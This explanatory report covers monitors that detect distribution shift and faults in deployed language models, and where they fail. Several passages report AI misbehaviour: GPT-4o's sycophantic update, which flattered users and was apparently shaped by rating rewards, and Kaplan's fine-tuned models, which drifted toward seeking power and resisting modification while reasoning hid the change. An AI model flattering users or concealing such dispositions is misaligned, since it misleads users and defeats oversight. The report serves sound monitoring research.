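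Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens may be part of the problem. Suppose every normal text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and every abnormal text has one at (1, −1) and one at (−1, 1). All the averages are (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the groups. AP-OOD instead learns directions w and gives more weight to tokens that point along them. The weight of token z is proportional to

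exp(β w·z),

and the score adds up the squared differences between a text's weighted average and that of the whole reference set in each direction. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the weighted average of w·z is 1.93 for a normal text and 0 for an abnormal one. The squared difference is 0 for the first and about 3.7 for the second. Setting β to 0 restores the plain average.

On the Pile, this raised the average AUROC to 0.867. The advantage was smaller at a fixed false alarm rate of 5%, where AP-OOD missed 55.8% of abnormal texts and perplexity missed 59.3%. On 4chan posts, AP-OOD had a higher AUROC than perplexity (0.880 against 0.651) but missed 88% of the posts, while perplexity missed 73%.

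MOOD's results are consistent with this when the embeddings are comparable. When Feng and colleagues averaged the activations of an ordinary pretrained model, adding Mahalanobis distance gave an average recall of 39.3%, compared with 43.1% for perplexity. Mahalanobis distance beat perplexity only when it used the last-token activations of a model trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations, the same activations that produced the false alarms on Swahili.

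## Which harmless changes set off an alarm?

Harmless Swahili text set off the distance monitor that Feng and colleagues tested because the monitor had been exposed to almost no Swahili before. False alarms can also come from changes in what users ask, longer or shorter replies, different wording in answers to the same question, and correct answers to questions nobody has asked before. Repeated testing adds further false alarms in any monitor. Each cause needs its own remedy, and every remedy has drawbacks.

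### A reference set that is too narrow or too old

As with the refund replies earlier, the false alarm rate can be 1% overall but much higher for one group. If only 100 of the travel company's calibration replies are about ferries and 60 of them score above the threshold, the false alarm rate for ferry replies is 60%.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which estimates how much of the web is AI-written. They used AI-text detectors, which do a different job from distributional-fit monitors but also raise false alarms. One detector raised fewer false alarms than another on .gov and .edu websites but more on .com websites. To estimate such errors, they used pages collected before 2022, when hardly any contained AI text, so nearly every flag was a false alarm. They allowed the error rate to differ by language, type of website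 and length of text. The travel company could do the same with replies from a month that its staff have checked.

A difference in false-alarm rates between groups can also come from the choice of test items. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial safety classifier, which wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless texts written in Ukrainian and 1.3% of harmless English ones. The language is probably not the cause, because all of those Ukrainian false alarms were on texts that differ only slightly from harmful ones, and the rate on Ukrainian translations of the English texts was just 0.8%. Small groups also make such comparisons harder. The classifier raised no false alarms in three categories of English text, but each category had only 115 to 118 harmless texts, so the true rate could be as high as 3.2%.

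Reference sets also go out of date. The travel company's staff approved theirs in March, so if a new night train starts running in June, even correct replies about it will be unlike the examples in the set until someone adds new ones.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, but the 100 ferry replies are barely enough for this. To aim for a 1% false alarm rate, the company has to set the threshold at the highest of the 100 scores, and there is still a 13% chance that the true rate is above 2%. The higher threshold will also let more faulty ferry replies through. The other remedy is to widen the training envelope by adding examples to the reference set, as Feng and colleagues did with 20 Swahili conversations.

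### More refund questions, the same answers

Suppose refund questions rise from 10% to 20% of the travel company's traffic, and the assistant answers every kind of question as before. It apologises in 60% of refund replies and 5% of other replies.

| | Share of replies in March | Share of replies in June | With an apology in March | With an apology in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 10% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
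| Everything else | 90% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| All replies | 100% | 100% | 10.5% | 16% |

A test at the 5% level needs about 590 replies from each month to detect the rise from 10.5% to 16% with 80% power. The assistant writes that many in under nine minutes. The test correctly detects a change in the distribution, even though the assistant itself hasn't changed.

If the company compares refund replies only with refund replies, and other replies only with other replies, it will find that the apology rates are unchanged at 60% and 5%, so only the usual chance alarms remain. This comparison can also reveal a change that the overall rate hides. If apologies had fallen to 32.5% of refund replies while refund questions doubled, the overall rate would have stayed at 10.5%.

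The company needs a way to sort the questions, and each comparison now has fewer replies. The company also runs more tests, so each one has to be stricter.

Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, extend this idea to contexts that don't fall into distinct groups, such as the time of day. In their example, a camera's night-time pictures may show only wolves and owls. The operator doesn't want alarms about this, but an owl in a daytime batch should still count as a change. Cobb and Van Looveren note that operators often respond to unwanted alarms by making the detector less sensitive, which also causes it to miss changes that matter.

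Their method is a version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

1. Set aside about a quarter of the new items and note their contexts.
2. For each of these contexts, compute the MMD between old and new items, giving most of the weight to items with a similar context.
3. Average the results.

An ordinary permutation test would set the wrong threshold because it treats the labels "March" and "June" as interchangeable, when a refund reply is now more likely to come from June. Cobb and Van Looveren therefore train a classifier to estimate, from context alone, the probability that each item belongs to the new batch, and reassign the labels with those probabilities. With equal batches from the two months, a refund reply would get the label "June" two-thirds of the time.

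In simulations, narrowing the contexts even slightly ruined the calibration of conventional tests, while this method kept its intended false alarm rate. On photographs in six broad classes, the method detected change better than ordinary MMD when only one or two classes had changed, and about as well when three or more had. The adjustment therefore doesn't have to reduce sensitivity, but it does require the reference set to contain every context that appears in the new batch.

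The choice of context determines which changes the monitor will ignore. The travel company should sort by the customer's question, not by the topic of the reply. If a fault made the assistant answer luggage questions with refund rules, sorting by reply would make the fault look like a harmless rise in refund questions.

A new mix of questions can also cause harm without any change in the model. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening condition. A shift towards young adults is harmless, because the training data include many of them and their risk is easier to predict, but a shift towards patients much older than those in the training data could make the predictions unreliable. The company should therefore record changes in the mix even if they don't set off the main alarm.

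### Longer and shorter replies

Shorter replies can set off false alarms even when the score is averaged over tokens, because an average over fewer tokens varies more. Suppose the surprise of each token in normal replies is independent, with a mean of 2 nats and a standard deviation of 3. The average over 100 tokens then has a standard deviation of 3/√100 = 0.3, so a threshold of 2.7 flags about 1% of replies. Over 25 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.6, and the same threshold flags about 12%. If the assistant starts to answer more briefly, the false alarm rate can therefore rise twelvefold, even though each token is as predictable as before.

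Length can also make a poor monitor look good in tests. Suppose 90% of spam messages are long and 20% of normal ones are. A score that measures only whether a message is long will have an AUROC of 0.85 at detecting spam.

Saghir checked for this by sorting texts into bins by number of tokens and drawing equal numbers of normal and abnormal texts from each bin. The table gives the AUROC before and after this matching for three scores that use a language model's internal representations.

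| Score | Spam, all lengths | Spam, matched | Jailbreaks, all lengths | Jailbreaks, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread and drift of the representations (Input-D²H) | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| Changes in distance between layers (Input-TV) | 0.528 | 0.805 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the reference centre | 0.828 | 0.848 | 0.765 | 0.850 |

The first score was the best of the three on spam before matching for length and close to chance afterwards. The second improved greatly, so differences in length had been hiding useful information. Matching did not fix the backward ranking of hateful tweets. It also changes which texts are in the test. For the distance score, only 30% of the usable spam data remained, so the matched figures describe texts of lengths that both groups share, not spam in general.

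An operator can correct for length by setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths. This makes the monitor less sensitive to faults that show up mainly as a change in length, such as replies that stop halfway through. The operator can catch these by tracking average length separately, which takes almost no extra work.

### The same question, a different answer

A model can give different replies to the same request even when nothing about it has changed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each and divided the number of different answers by the number of runs. (Nicholson calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", although it involves no change over time.)

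| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, through OpenAI's interface | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run locally | 0.09 | 0.99 |

In 30 runs, 0.24 corresponds to about seven different answers and 0.09 to about three. Thirty identical answers would give 0.03. Slightly rewording the prompts raised the figures at temperature 0 to 0.57 and 0.27. The measure counts a harmless paraphrase as a new answer, so it overstates how much the meaning varies.

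At a temperature of 0.7, the model chooses tokens partly at random, so variation is expected. At temperature 0, it always takes the token with the highest score, and any variation comes from rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

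*LLM-42* (2026) explains that a busy server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. When two tokens have almost the same score, the tiny difference in the sums can change which one the model picks, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). Every later token then follows from different text. Batch size can't fully explain Nicholson's results, because the Llama model processed one request at a time with fixed random seeds and its output still varied.

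Variation between runs of the same system mostly affects monitors that compare new replies with stored ones. A score threshold already allows for it if the calibration replies came from the same system with the same settings. A company that replays stored requests should first compare the old version with itself. Suppose it replays 2,000 requests. The outcome differs for 12% of them between two runs of the old version, and for 13% between the old version and the new one. The difference of 1 point has a standard error of about 1 point, so it isn't evidence of a change. To detect a real difference of that size 80% of the time, the company would need about 17,000 requests. If it compared exact wording at a temperature of 0.7, nearly all replies would differ in both comparisons, and the test would be useless.

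Engineers can also remove much of the variation at its source. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size at temperature 0. Accuracy varied substantially with a common 16-bit number format and hardly at all with 32-bit numbers, which use twice as much memory. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes specially written software that gives identical outputs whatever the batch. Neither approach removes the randomness deliberately added by using a higher temperature.

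### Correct answers that resemble nothing in the training data

An assistant might help a customer whose flight was cancelled by a strike by working out a route with a night ferry, two regional trains and a wheelchair-accessible taxi. Every connection exists, but no approved reply resembles this one. A distance-based monitor will probably flag it, even though developers train models on general data so that the models can handle new cases. Li and colleagues argue that such methods wrongly equate distance between features with coming from another distribution, and that larger models and more data don't fix this.

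None of the text benchmarks described so far has a test set of correct but original answers, so we can't use them to measure how often monitors flag such answers. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, and it rejected many altered images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Adding examples can't prevent these alarms, because the next original answer will differ from those too. The company has to check whether the answer is right. A program can do this by looking up each connection in the timetable, but only a person can judge many other kinds of reply. This suggests that the company should base its alarms on errors instead of unfamiliarity.

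### Raising the alarm only when errors increase

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, do this with a small number of human checks and a large number of automatic ones. A second model judges the replies, and the humans' checks correct for its mistakes. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate is

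R = J_all + (H − J_checked),

where J_all is the error rate that the judge reports on the unchecked replies, H is the rate that humans find in the checked sample, and J_checked is the judge's rate on that same sample. If the judge reports errors in 6% of all replies and in 5% of the checked sample, and humans find errors in 8% of the sample, the estimate is 6 + (8 − 5) = 9%.

The monitor averages these estimates from the start of deployment and computes a lower bound on the error rate that accounts for chance and repeated checks. It raises an alarm when this bound is above the highest plausible normal error rate plus a tolerance the operator chooses. The limit on false alarms holds however bad the judge is, because a bad judge only makes the estimates noisier. But the monitor needs correct answers for a random sample at every step.

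In a test with a small language model that answered exam-style questions, the researchers added harder questions from step 200. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, or at step 530 when the monitor used only the human labels. With a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, it came at about step 450. Each step had one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones, so the model answered thousands of questions between the change and the alarm. The usual setting in these experiments also allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit on false alarms would lengthen the delay.

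Part of the delay comes from averaging over all the days since the start. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 200 days and then jumps to 15%, and the operator tolerates a rise of 5 points. The running average won't reach the 10% limit for another 200 days.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current error rate instead. They use a bettor like the one who bet on apologies. After each decision, the monitor learns the loss z, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and multiplies the bettor's money by

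1 + λ(z − ε),

where ε is the highest acceptable error rate and λ is the stake. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 2, an error multiplies the money by 2.8 and a correct answer by 0.8. If 10% of answers are wrong, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If 30% are wrong, it is 1.4, and the money typically grows tenfold in about 15 answers. An alarm at €10 has at most a 10% chance of ever being false. The bettor stakes nothing while the average loss is below ε, which avoids the steady losses of a bettor who always bets.

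This method makes no assumption about how the data change, but it needs the correct answer after every decision, and the loss must have a known maximum. The travel company would have to check every reply it monitors, so in practice it would monitor a small random sample. Timans and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on a model that predicts wear in a ship's gas turbine, not on generative models. In these tests, a plain running average of the errors gave too many false alarms, while the betting monitor controlled them but reacted later.

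### Predicting errors without any labels

D3M, from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tries to predict errors from disagreement between slightly different versions of a classifier:

1. **Train:** the researchers give the classifier a final layer that represents a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. They can then draw many alternative sets of predictions from it.
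2. **Calibrate:** they take a batch of normal inputs, find the alternative that disagrees most with the main classifier, and record its rate of disagreement. They repeat this for many batches.
3. **Deploy:** they compute the same maximum for a batch of new inputs and raise an alarm if it is above, say, 95% of the recorded values.

If the alternatives agree on unfamiliar inputs, the classifier probably still works there, so the monitor, D3M, raises no alarm. In one test, the classifier predicted deaths in hospital from records made before 2018. Its performance hardly fell on later records, although they differed from the earlier ones, and D3M gave fewer false alarms than methods that look for any shift. In another test, researchers trained a classifier on patients aged 18 to 52, then added more and more patients from other age groups to the test data. Performance dropped clearly, and D3M detected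 this about as well as its competitors.

The results were less reliable with small batches. On a heart disease dataset, D3M detected the known deterioration 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and the rates varied widely between runs.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer to a given input stays the same. If the travel company changes its refund rule, every version of the model may give the same outdated answer with high confidence, and the monitor will miss the error. Disagreement is also harder to define for text than for a fixed list of classes. Two replies can use different words and mean the same thing, so an operator would first need a way to compare meanings.

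### What a wider envelope lets through

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can add harmless oddities to the reference data, but this may also let through harmful replies that lie close to them. If a reviewer approves a reply that explains how to correct a misspelled name on a visa application, a monitor that uses the distance to the nearest example will then pass every reply within the threshold distance of that one. Those replies may include instructions for altering the date on a visa.

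A new example affects a nearest-neighbour monitor's scores only locally, but it can affect Mahalanobis distances much further away. In the earlier calculation, 20 Swahili examples raised the variance in one direction from 1 to 21. A reply 10 units out in that direction used to have 100 added to its squared distance and now has less than 5 added. The same happens to a reply 10 units out on the opposite side, even if it has nothing to do with Swahili, because variance doesn't depend on the sign of a deviation.

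Feng and colleagues' benchmark can't settle the objection, because it contains no harmful Swahili. Before adding a harmless group to the reference set, an operator should collect or write some harmful replies of the same kind and measure how many the monitor still catches. If it catches too few, the operator can leave the group out and send its replies to a cheaper check, such as a guard model that has been shown to work in Swahili.

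### What waiting for errors gives up

A monitor that relies on detecting errors can't warn anyone before they happen, and the correct answer may arrive late. If the assistant gives the wrong refund rule, the company may find out only when customers claim their money weeks later. Even when labels arrived promptly, the method that tracked errors directly was slower than WATCH in the earlier comparison.

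Average error rates are also the wrong measure for rare, serious failures. If one reply in 100,000 explains how to alter a visa, the error rate rises by only 0.001 percentage points, and an alarm sensitive enough to detect that would go off constantly. Error-based alarms therefore suit mistakes that are fairly common, easy to check and individually minor. Where a single failure would be intolerable, reviewing some harmless oddities is probably worth the effort.

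The company can also use the two kinds of monitor together, so that an alarm about unfamiliar replies prompts more checks instead of an immediate shutdown. For example, staff might check 50 random replies a day, plus 200 from any group that suddenly looks unusual. They would have to exclude the extra checks from the overall error estimate, or reweight them, because Zhang and colleagues' correction works only if the checked replies represent the whole stream.

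## Which real changes go unnoticed?

Distributional-fit scores caught almost none of MOOD's insecure code and lies about tools, and averaging can hide a short fault in a long reply. A better score might catch some of these failures. Other changes would go unnoticed even with a better score, because no single reply is abnormal.

Suppose a fault makes the travel company's assistant answer every question with one approved reply, "Please check your booking for details." A short proof shows that a monitor of single outputs will miss this:

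1. The monitor computes a fixed score s(y) for each reply y and raises an alarm when s(y) is above the threshold t.
2. At least one ordinary reply, y*, scores t or less. Otherwise the monitor would flag everything.
3. A model that always answers y* gets the score s(y*) every time, so it never sets off an alarm.

If the assistant now gives only one reply, and it used to give that reply once in 1,000 times, 99.9% of its former output has disappeared. The proof applies to perplexity, distance and guard models, but not to T3, whose measures depend on the other texts in the batch.

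The company could still notice that the alarms have stopped. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it expects about 1,000 a day, so a day with none is strong evidence of a change. It could also compare the whole distribution of scores with the usual one, but this check can miss changes too. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates a 2021 result that a different distribution of outputs can produce exactly the same distribution of scores, as long as different outputs can share a score. For example, "You can claim within 90 days of travel" and "You must claim before travel" might have the same score and each make up 5% of replies. If the assistant stops giving the second reply and gives the first 10% of the time, the distribution of scores doesn't change.

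Models can collapse onto ordinary answers, and a monitor won't flag any one of them because each is normal by itself. Only a count over many answers can reveal the collapse. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree in one word, up to eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers, although hundreds of other trees would have been correct. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data.

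Parikh counts exact matches, while some earlier studies compared embeddings. According to a reanalysis that Parikh cites, 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers had embeddings close enough to pass one such study's similarity threshold. A collapse check based on embeddings could therefore raise false alarms.

### What normal examples can't teach a monitor

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on monitors that learn only from normal examples. However many examples they have, no learning method can get as close as we like to the best possible rule for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions, because the two may overlap.

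Suppose normal outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and half of all outputs come from a fault. If the fault produces numbers between 0 and 0.5, the best rule flags that range. It catches every faulty output but also flags a quarter of the normal ones, for an overall error of 12.5%. If the fault produces numbers between 1.5 and 2 instead, the best rule flags that range and has the same error. The normal examples are identical in both cases, so the monitor can't learn from them which rule to use. Flagging both ranges gives an error of 25%, and more normal examples won't reduce it.

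The problem can remain even if normal and faulty outputs never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove this by showing that infinitely many normal distributions are consistent with any finite set of examples. They also show that detection becomes possible under extra assumptions, such as a gap of known size between the two groups. A nearest-neighbour monitor can then use the gap as its threshold. If the gap is more than 1 unit, the monitor can safely accept everything within 1 unit of a reference example, and its false alarm rate falls towards zero as the reference set grows.

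Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that monitors may do well on benchmarks because the data have helpful properties like this. The travel company can probably count on a gap between its approved replies and a soup recipe, but not between a correct refund rule and a wrong one. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection method to work everywhere.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) points out that out-of-distribution detection is closely related to learning from positive examples only. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a version of this problem in which a detector is given only correct statements as examples and must decide whether a model ever produces incorrect ones. They prove that this is typically impossible, even with unlimited examples and computing power.

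Suppose, for example, that an airline may or may not limit how many days after travel customers can claim a refund, and its assistant tells them there is no limit. The detector receives only correct examples, such as "A claim after 3 days is valid." If there really is no limit, the detector must eventually accept the assistant's answer. But by then it has received only finitely many examples, perhaps up to day 90, and all of them would also be correct if the limit were 90 days. If it instead waits, receives no example for a later day and rejects the answer, an example for day 91 may then arrive. This can keep happening at later days, so the detector may never settle on a verdict.

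One labelled error, such as "A claim after 91 days is invalid", would settle the question. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is always possible in their setting if the detector also gets statements labelled as incorrect. These theorems don't predict how often a real monitor will fail, but they show that more normal examples can't always replace examples of faults.

### Copies of the training data

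An exact copy of a reference example has a nearest-neighbour distance of 0, the best possible score, which can hide a serious fault. For example, if an approved reply contains a customer's name and booking reference, an assistant that repeats it to someone else leaks private information, but the monitor scores the reply as a perfect fit.

Comparing batches doesn't necessarily reveal that a model is copying its training data. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) consider a "copycat" that only outputs its training images in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID) from the training set is 0. Even when they measured FID against test images, the copycat scored better than the best real generators. This makes sense because training and test images come from the same source and have nearly the same mean and covariance.

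*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020) solves the problem by comparing training examples and generated outputs with a third sample, real examples held out of training. The test measures the distance from each generated output and each held-out example to its nearest training example. Its statistic is the share of pairs of one generated output and one held-out example in which the generated output is farther from its nearest training example.

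Suppose four held-out replies are at distances of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 from the training data, and four generated replies are at 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.0. The generated reply is farther away in 4 of the 16 possible pairs, so the statistic is 0.25. A value near 0.5 is ideal, and a value well below it means the model is copying. This is the same calculation as an AUROC, with the generated replies as the abnormal group. An ordinary monitor misses copying because it flags scores that are too high, and copying makes them too low.

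The overall statistic can miss copying in one region if the model strays too far from the training data in another, because the two can cancel out, as one of the test's developers explains on the UCSD ML blog. The researchers therefore divide the data into groups of similar items and test each group separately. They found that BigGAN, an image generator, copied heavily at all but its most varied settings. Even at the most varied setting, some groups showed copying, such as pictures of coffee with a cup and saucer.

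Jiralerspong and colleagues' measure detects copying by placing a bell-shaped distribution around each generated image and choosing the widths that best fit the training images. The distribution around a copy gets a width close to zero, because a training image lies exactly at its centre. This narrow distribution gives almost no probability to test images, which worsens the model's overall score.

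Both methods need held-out data that the generator was not trained on. The travel company kept its 10,000 calibration replies out of the monitor's reference set, but if developers trained the assistant on those replies, it could copy them too, and the comparison would be useless. The company should also ignore harmless copies, such as a standard greeting.

### A change that appears when reasoning is off

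Some changes show up only under settings that nobody is testing. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of subtly harmful answers varied between versions, and the rest were correct. The two models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase.

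Kaplan then asked both models questions unrelated to medicine. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether each model would turn down resources, access or influence beyond what its task needed. Other sets tested whether it accepted being stopped or modified and whether it refused harmful requests. A separate language model classified the answers.

Kaplan ran every test twice to find out how much the results varied by chance. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the first set of questions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected from chance alone.

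The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers on the first set of questions. Each figure is in percentage points, relative to the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
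| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

When the model reasoned before answering, it showed no detectable change until 90% of the training answers were harmful. Without reasoning, the same model had changed greatly at 75%, and it gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% when it reasoned first.

In a separate run at 75%, 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the drop from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler may also have hidden part of the change, but that result is less certain. Reading the reasoning would not have exposed the problem, since the classifier rated about 95% of it acceptable at 75%, the same as the answers.

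Kaplan compares the behaviour of two versions of a model and doesn't measure how well replies fit the training data. Behaviour can change between versions while the replies still fit the latest training data well. For example, the version trained only on harmful advice fits that data very well when it gives more harmful advice.

Readings of the model's internal activations moved steadily with the share of harmful content in the fine-tuning data, so a distance computed from activations might have revealed the change. But fine-tuning on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then moved it. A monitor sensitive enough to catch the harmful change would probably have flagged the harmless one too.

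An average over many behaviours can also hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found no clear change in the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour, even though the score for declining extra resources fell by about 18 points.

The experiments used two small models and tested most proportions of harmful training data with only one training run. The results still give the travel company a reason to test its assistant with reasoning both on and off. A monitor of live replies covers only the current setting, so a hidden change could appear when the company turns reasoning off to save money.

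### Three changes that company checks missed

In three episodes, real changes in widely used models got past ordinary checks. OpenAI and Anthropic don't report running distributional-fit monitors, so the judgements below about which scores could have detected the changes are this report's own.

**Goblins in ChatGPT.** OpenAI's evaluations and training metrics did not flag its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time. It connected the habit to the "Nerdy" personality only months later, after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4.

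Scoring replies one at a time would almost certainly have missed the habit of mentioning goblins, but comparing word counts across thousands of replies from each model would probably have caught it. Sorting the replies by personality would have made the habit even more obvious, because Nerdy replies mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives no figure for the size of the change. Results from OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided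 to launch. By April 27, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI began restoring the old version on April 28.

The trial may have been a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating as a training reward. OpenAI believes this reward probably amplified the sycophancy. The trial may therefore have partly measured how well the model had learned to earn good ratings.

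A general two-sample test between the old and new versions would probably have raised an alarm, but it would also do so for almost any update that changes a model's style. Richter and colleagues' audit would have been more useful, with a score for sycophancy and a limit on how much that score could rise, but somebody would have had to choose to measure sycophancy beforehand. A fit score for single replies might have caught the worst cases. In MOOD, the combined monitor flagged about 60% of extremely sycophantic replies, but milder flattery is probably harder to detect.

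**Degraded replies from Claude.** Three faults in the systems that serve Claude overlapped in August and September 2025. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5, and a routine change on August 29 raised the share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour. The second fault caused stray Thai and Chinese characters to appear in replies. The third sometimes removed the most probable token from the model's choices.

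Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and initial releases to small groups. It says its evaluations were too noisy and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the relevant conversations. Users' reports led to the investigation, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual complaints.

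Different scores would have suited the three faults. A search for unexpected alphabets, or for the single most surprising token, could have caught the stray characters. To detect the missing tokens, engineers could have recomputed the probabilities on another system and checked them against outputs generated at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable token unless rounding reverses a near-tie.

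The misrouted requests were harder to detect in the overall stream. Suppose the wrong server shifts a quality score by half a standard deviation. If it handles a share q of the requests, the overall average moves by only 0.5q standard deviations. A test at the 5% level with 80% power then needs about

n = 2 × 2.8² / (0.5q)²

replies from each period. That is 980,000 replies when q is 0.8% and 2,450 when it is 16%. If engineers compared the two types of server directly, they would need only about 63 replies from each. The test would have to record which server produced each reply, information that the text itself doesn't contain.

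A later episode shows that the harm from a visible change can still go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes an instruction added on April 16, 2026, which told Anthropic's coding tool to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while investigating users' complaints, one showed a 3% drop. A monitor of reply length would probably have raised an alarm immediately, but shorter replies were the purpose of the instruction, so only a check of the code itself could show that quality had fallen.

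### A reference set that already contains the fault

OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause of the goblin mentions in its models' outputs. It later found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, the model's outputs mention creatures more often, and some of those outputs become training data.

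A monitor built on that data could fail to flag the habit. Suppose "goblin" appears in 5.5 of every 1,000 fine-tuning examples and 5.5 of every 1,000 replies. The monitor would detect no change in the word's frequency. If an older reference set has 2 per 1,000, the same replies show a rise of 175%. A language model trained on the newer data would also assign the word a higher probability, which would lower the perplexity it measures where the word appears.

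The company can avoid this by keeping a reference set from before the habit began, but it may not know when that was. It could clean the data instead, but it would need to know what to remove. OpenAI's search also found that the model overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Another company's model may have the same habit. If nearly all models answer "oak", comparing them won't show that the answer has become too common.

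### A reference set that follows the drift

Operators sometimes update the reference set with recent outputs to keep it current. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes a fixed reference from a moving one, where the monitor compares the newest data with the data just before it. In its documentation on *baseline type*, the monitoring company Fiddler recommends a moving baseline for detecting sudden changes and a fixed one for measuring absolute drift.

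A moving reference can absorb a slow change completely. Suppose a daily average rises by v each day, and the monitor compares it with the average of the previous W days. Those days are on average (W + 1)/2 days old, so the difference is always

v(W + 1)/2.

If v is 0.01 standard deviations and W is 7, the difference stays at 0.04 however long the drift lasts, even though the daily average rises by 3.65 standard deviations in a year. The CUSUM chart described earlier subtracts 0.5 a day, so a difference of 0.04 would hardly ever build up to an alarm. With a fixed reference, the difference would pass 0.5 after 50 days, and the chart would probably raise an alarm within about another month.

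Disease surveillance has a partial remedy. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes control charts that compare each day with a 50-day baseline but leave a 10-day gap between them, so that the start of an outbreak doesn't immediately enter the baseline. The system also filters suspected outbreaks out of the baseline. For the slow drift above, these settings would raise the difference to 0.355 standard deviations, which is easier to detect but still doesn't grow with time.

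A monitor that chooses its own new reference examples can also choose the wrong ones. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) studied detectors that add items from the live stream to their reference collections without human labels. Some keep a collection of abnormal examples and add the most suspicious new items to it. If a batch contains no real anomalies, the detector adds normal items to that collection, and similar normal items then look more suspicious.

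Balachandran describes this loop with a simple equation. If a share ρ of the collection is already wrong, the probability that the next addition is wrong is about a + bρ. The share settles where these are equal:

ρ = a / (1 − b).

With a = 0.02, the share of wrong items in the collection settles at 4% if b is 0.5 and at 40% if b is 0.95. If b reaches 1, every item in the collection is eventually wrong. Balachandran measured values of b just below 1. When real anomalies were rare and came in bursts, normal items made up more than 90% of the "abnormal" collection, and the average AUROC fell by 0.163. Detectors that added items to a normal collection made the opposite mistake of adding anomalies to it, but their AUROC fell by only 0.026.

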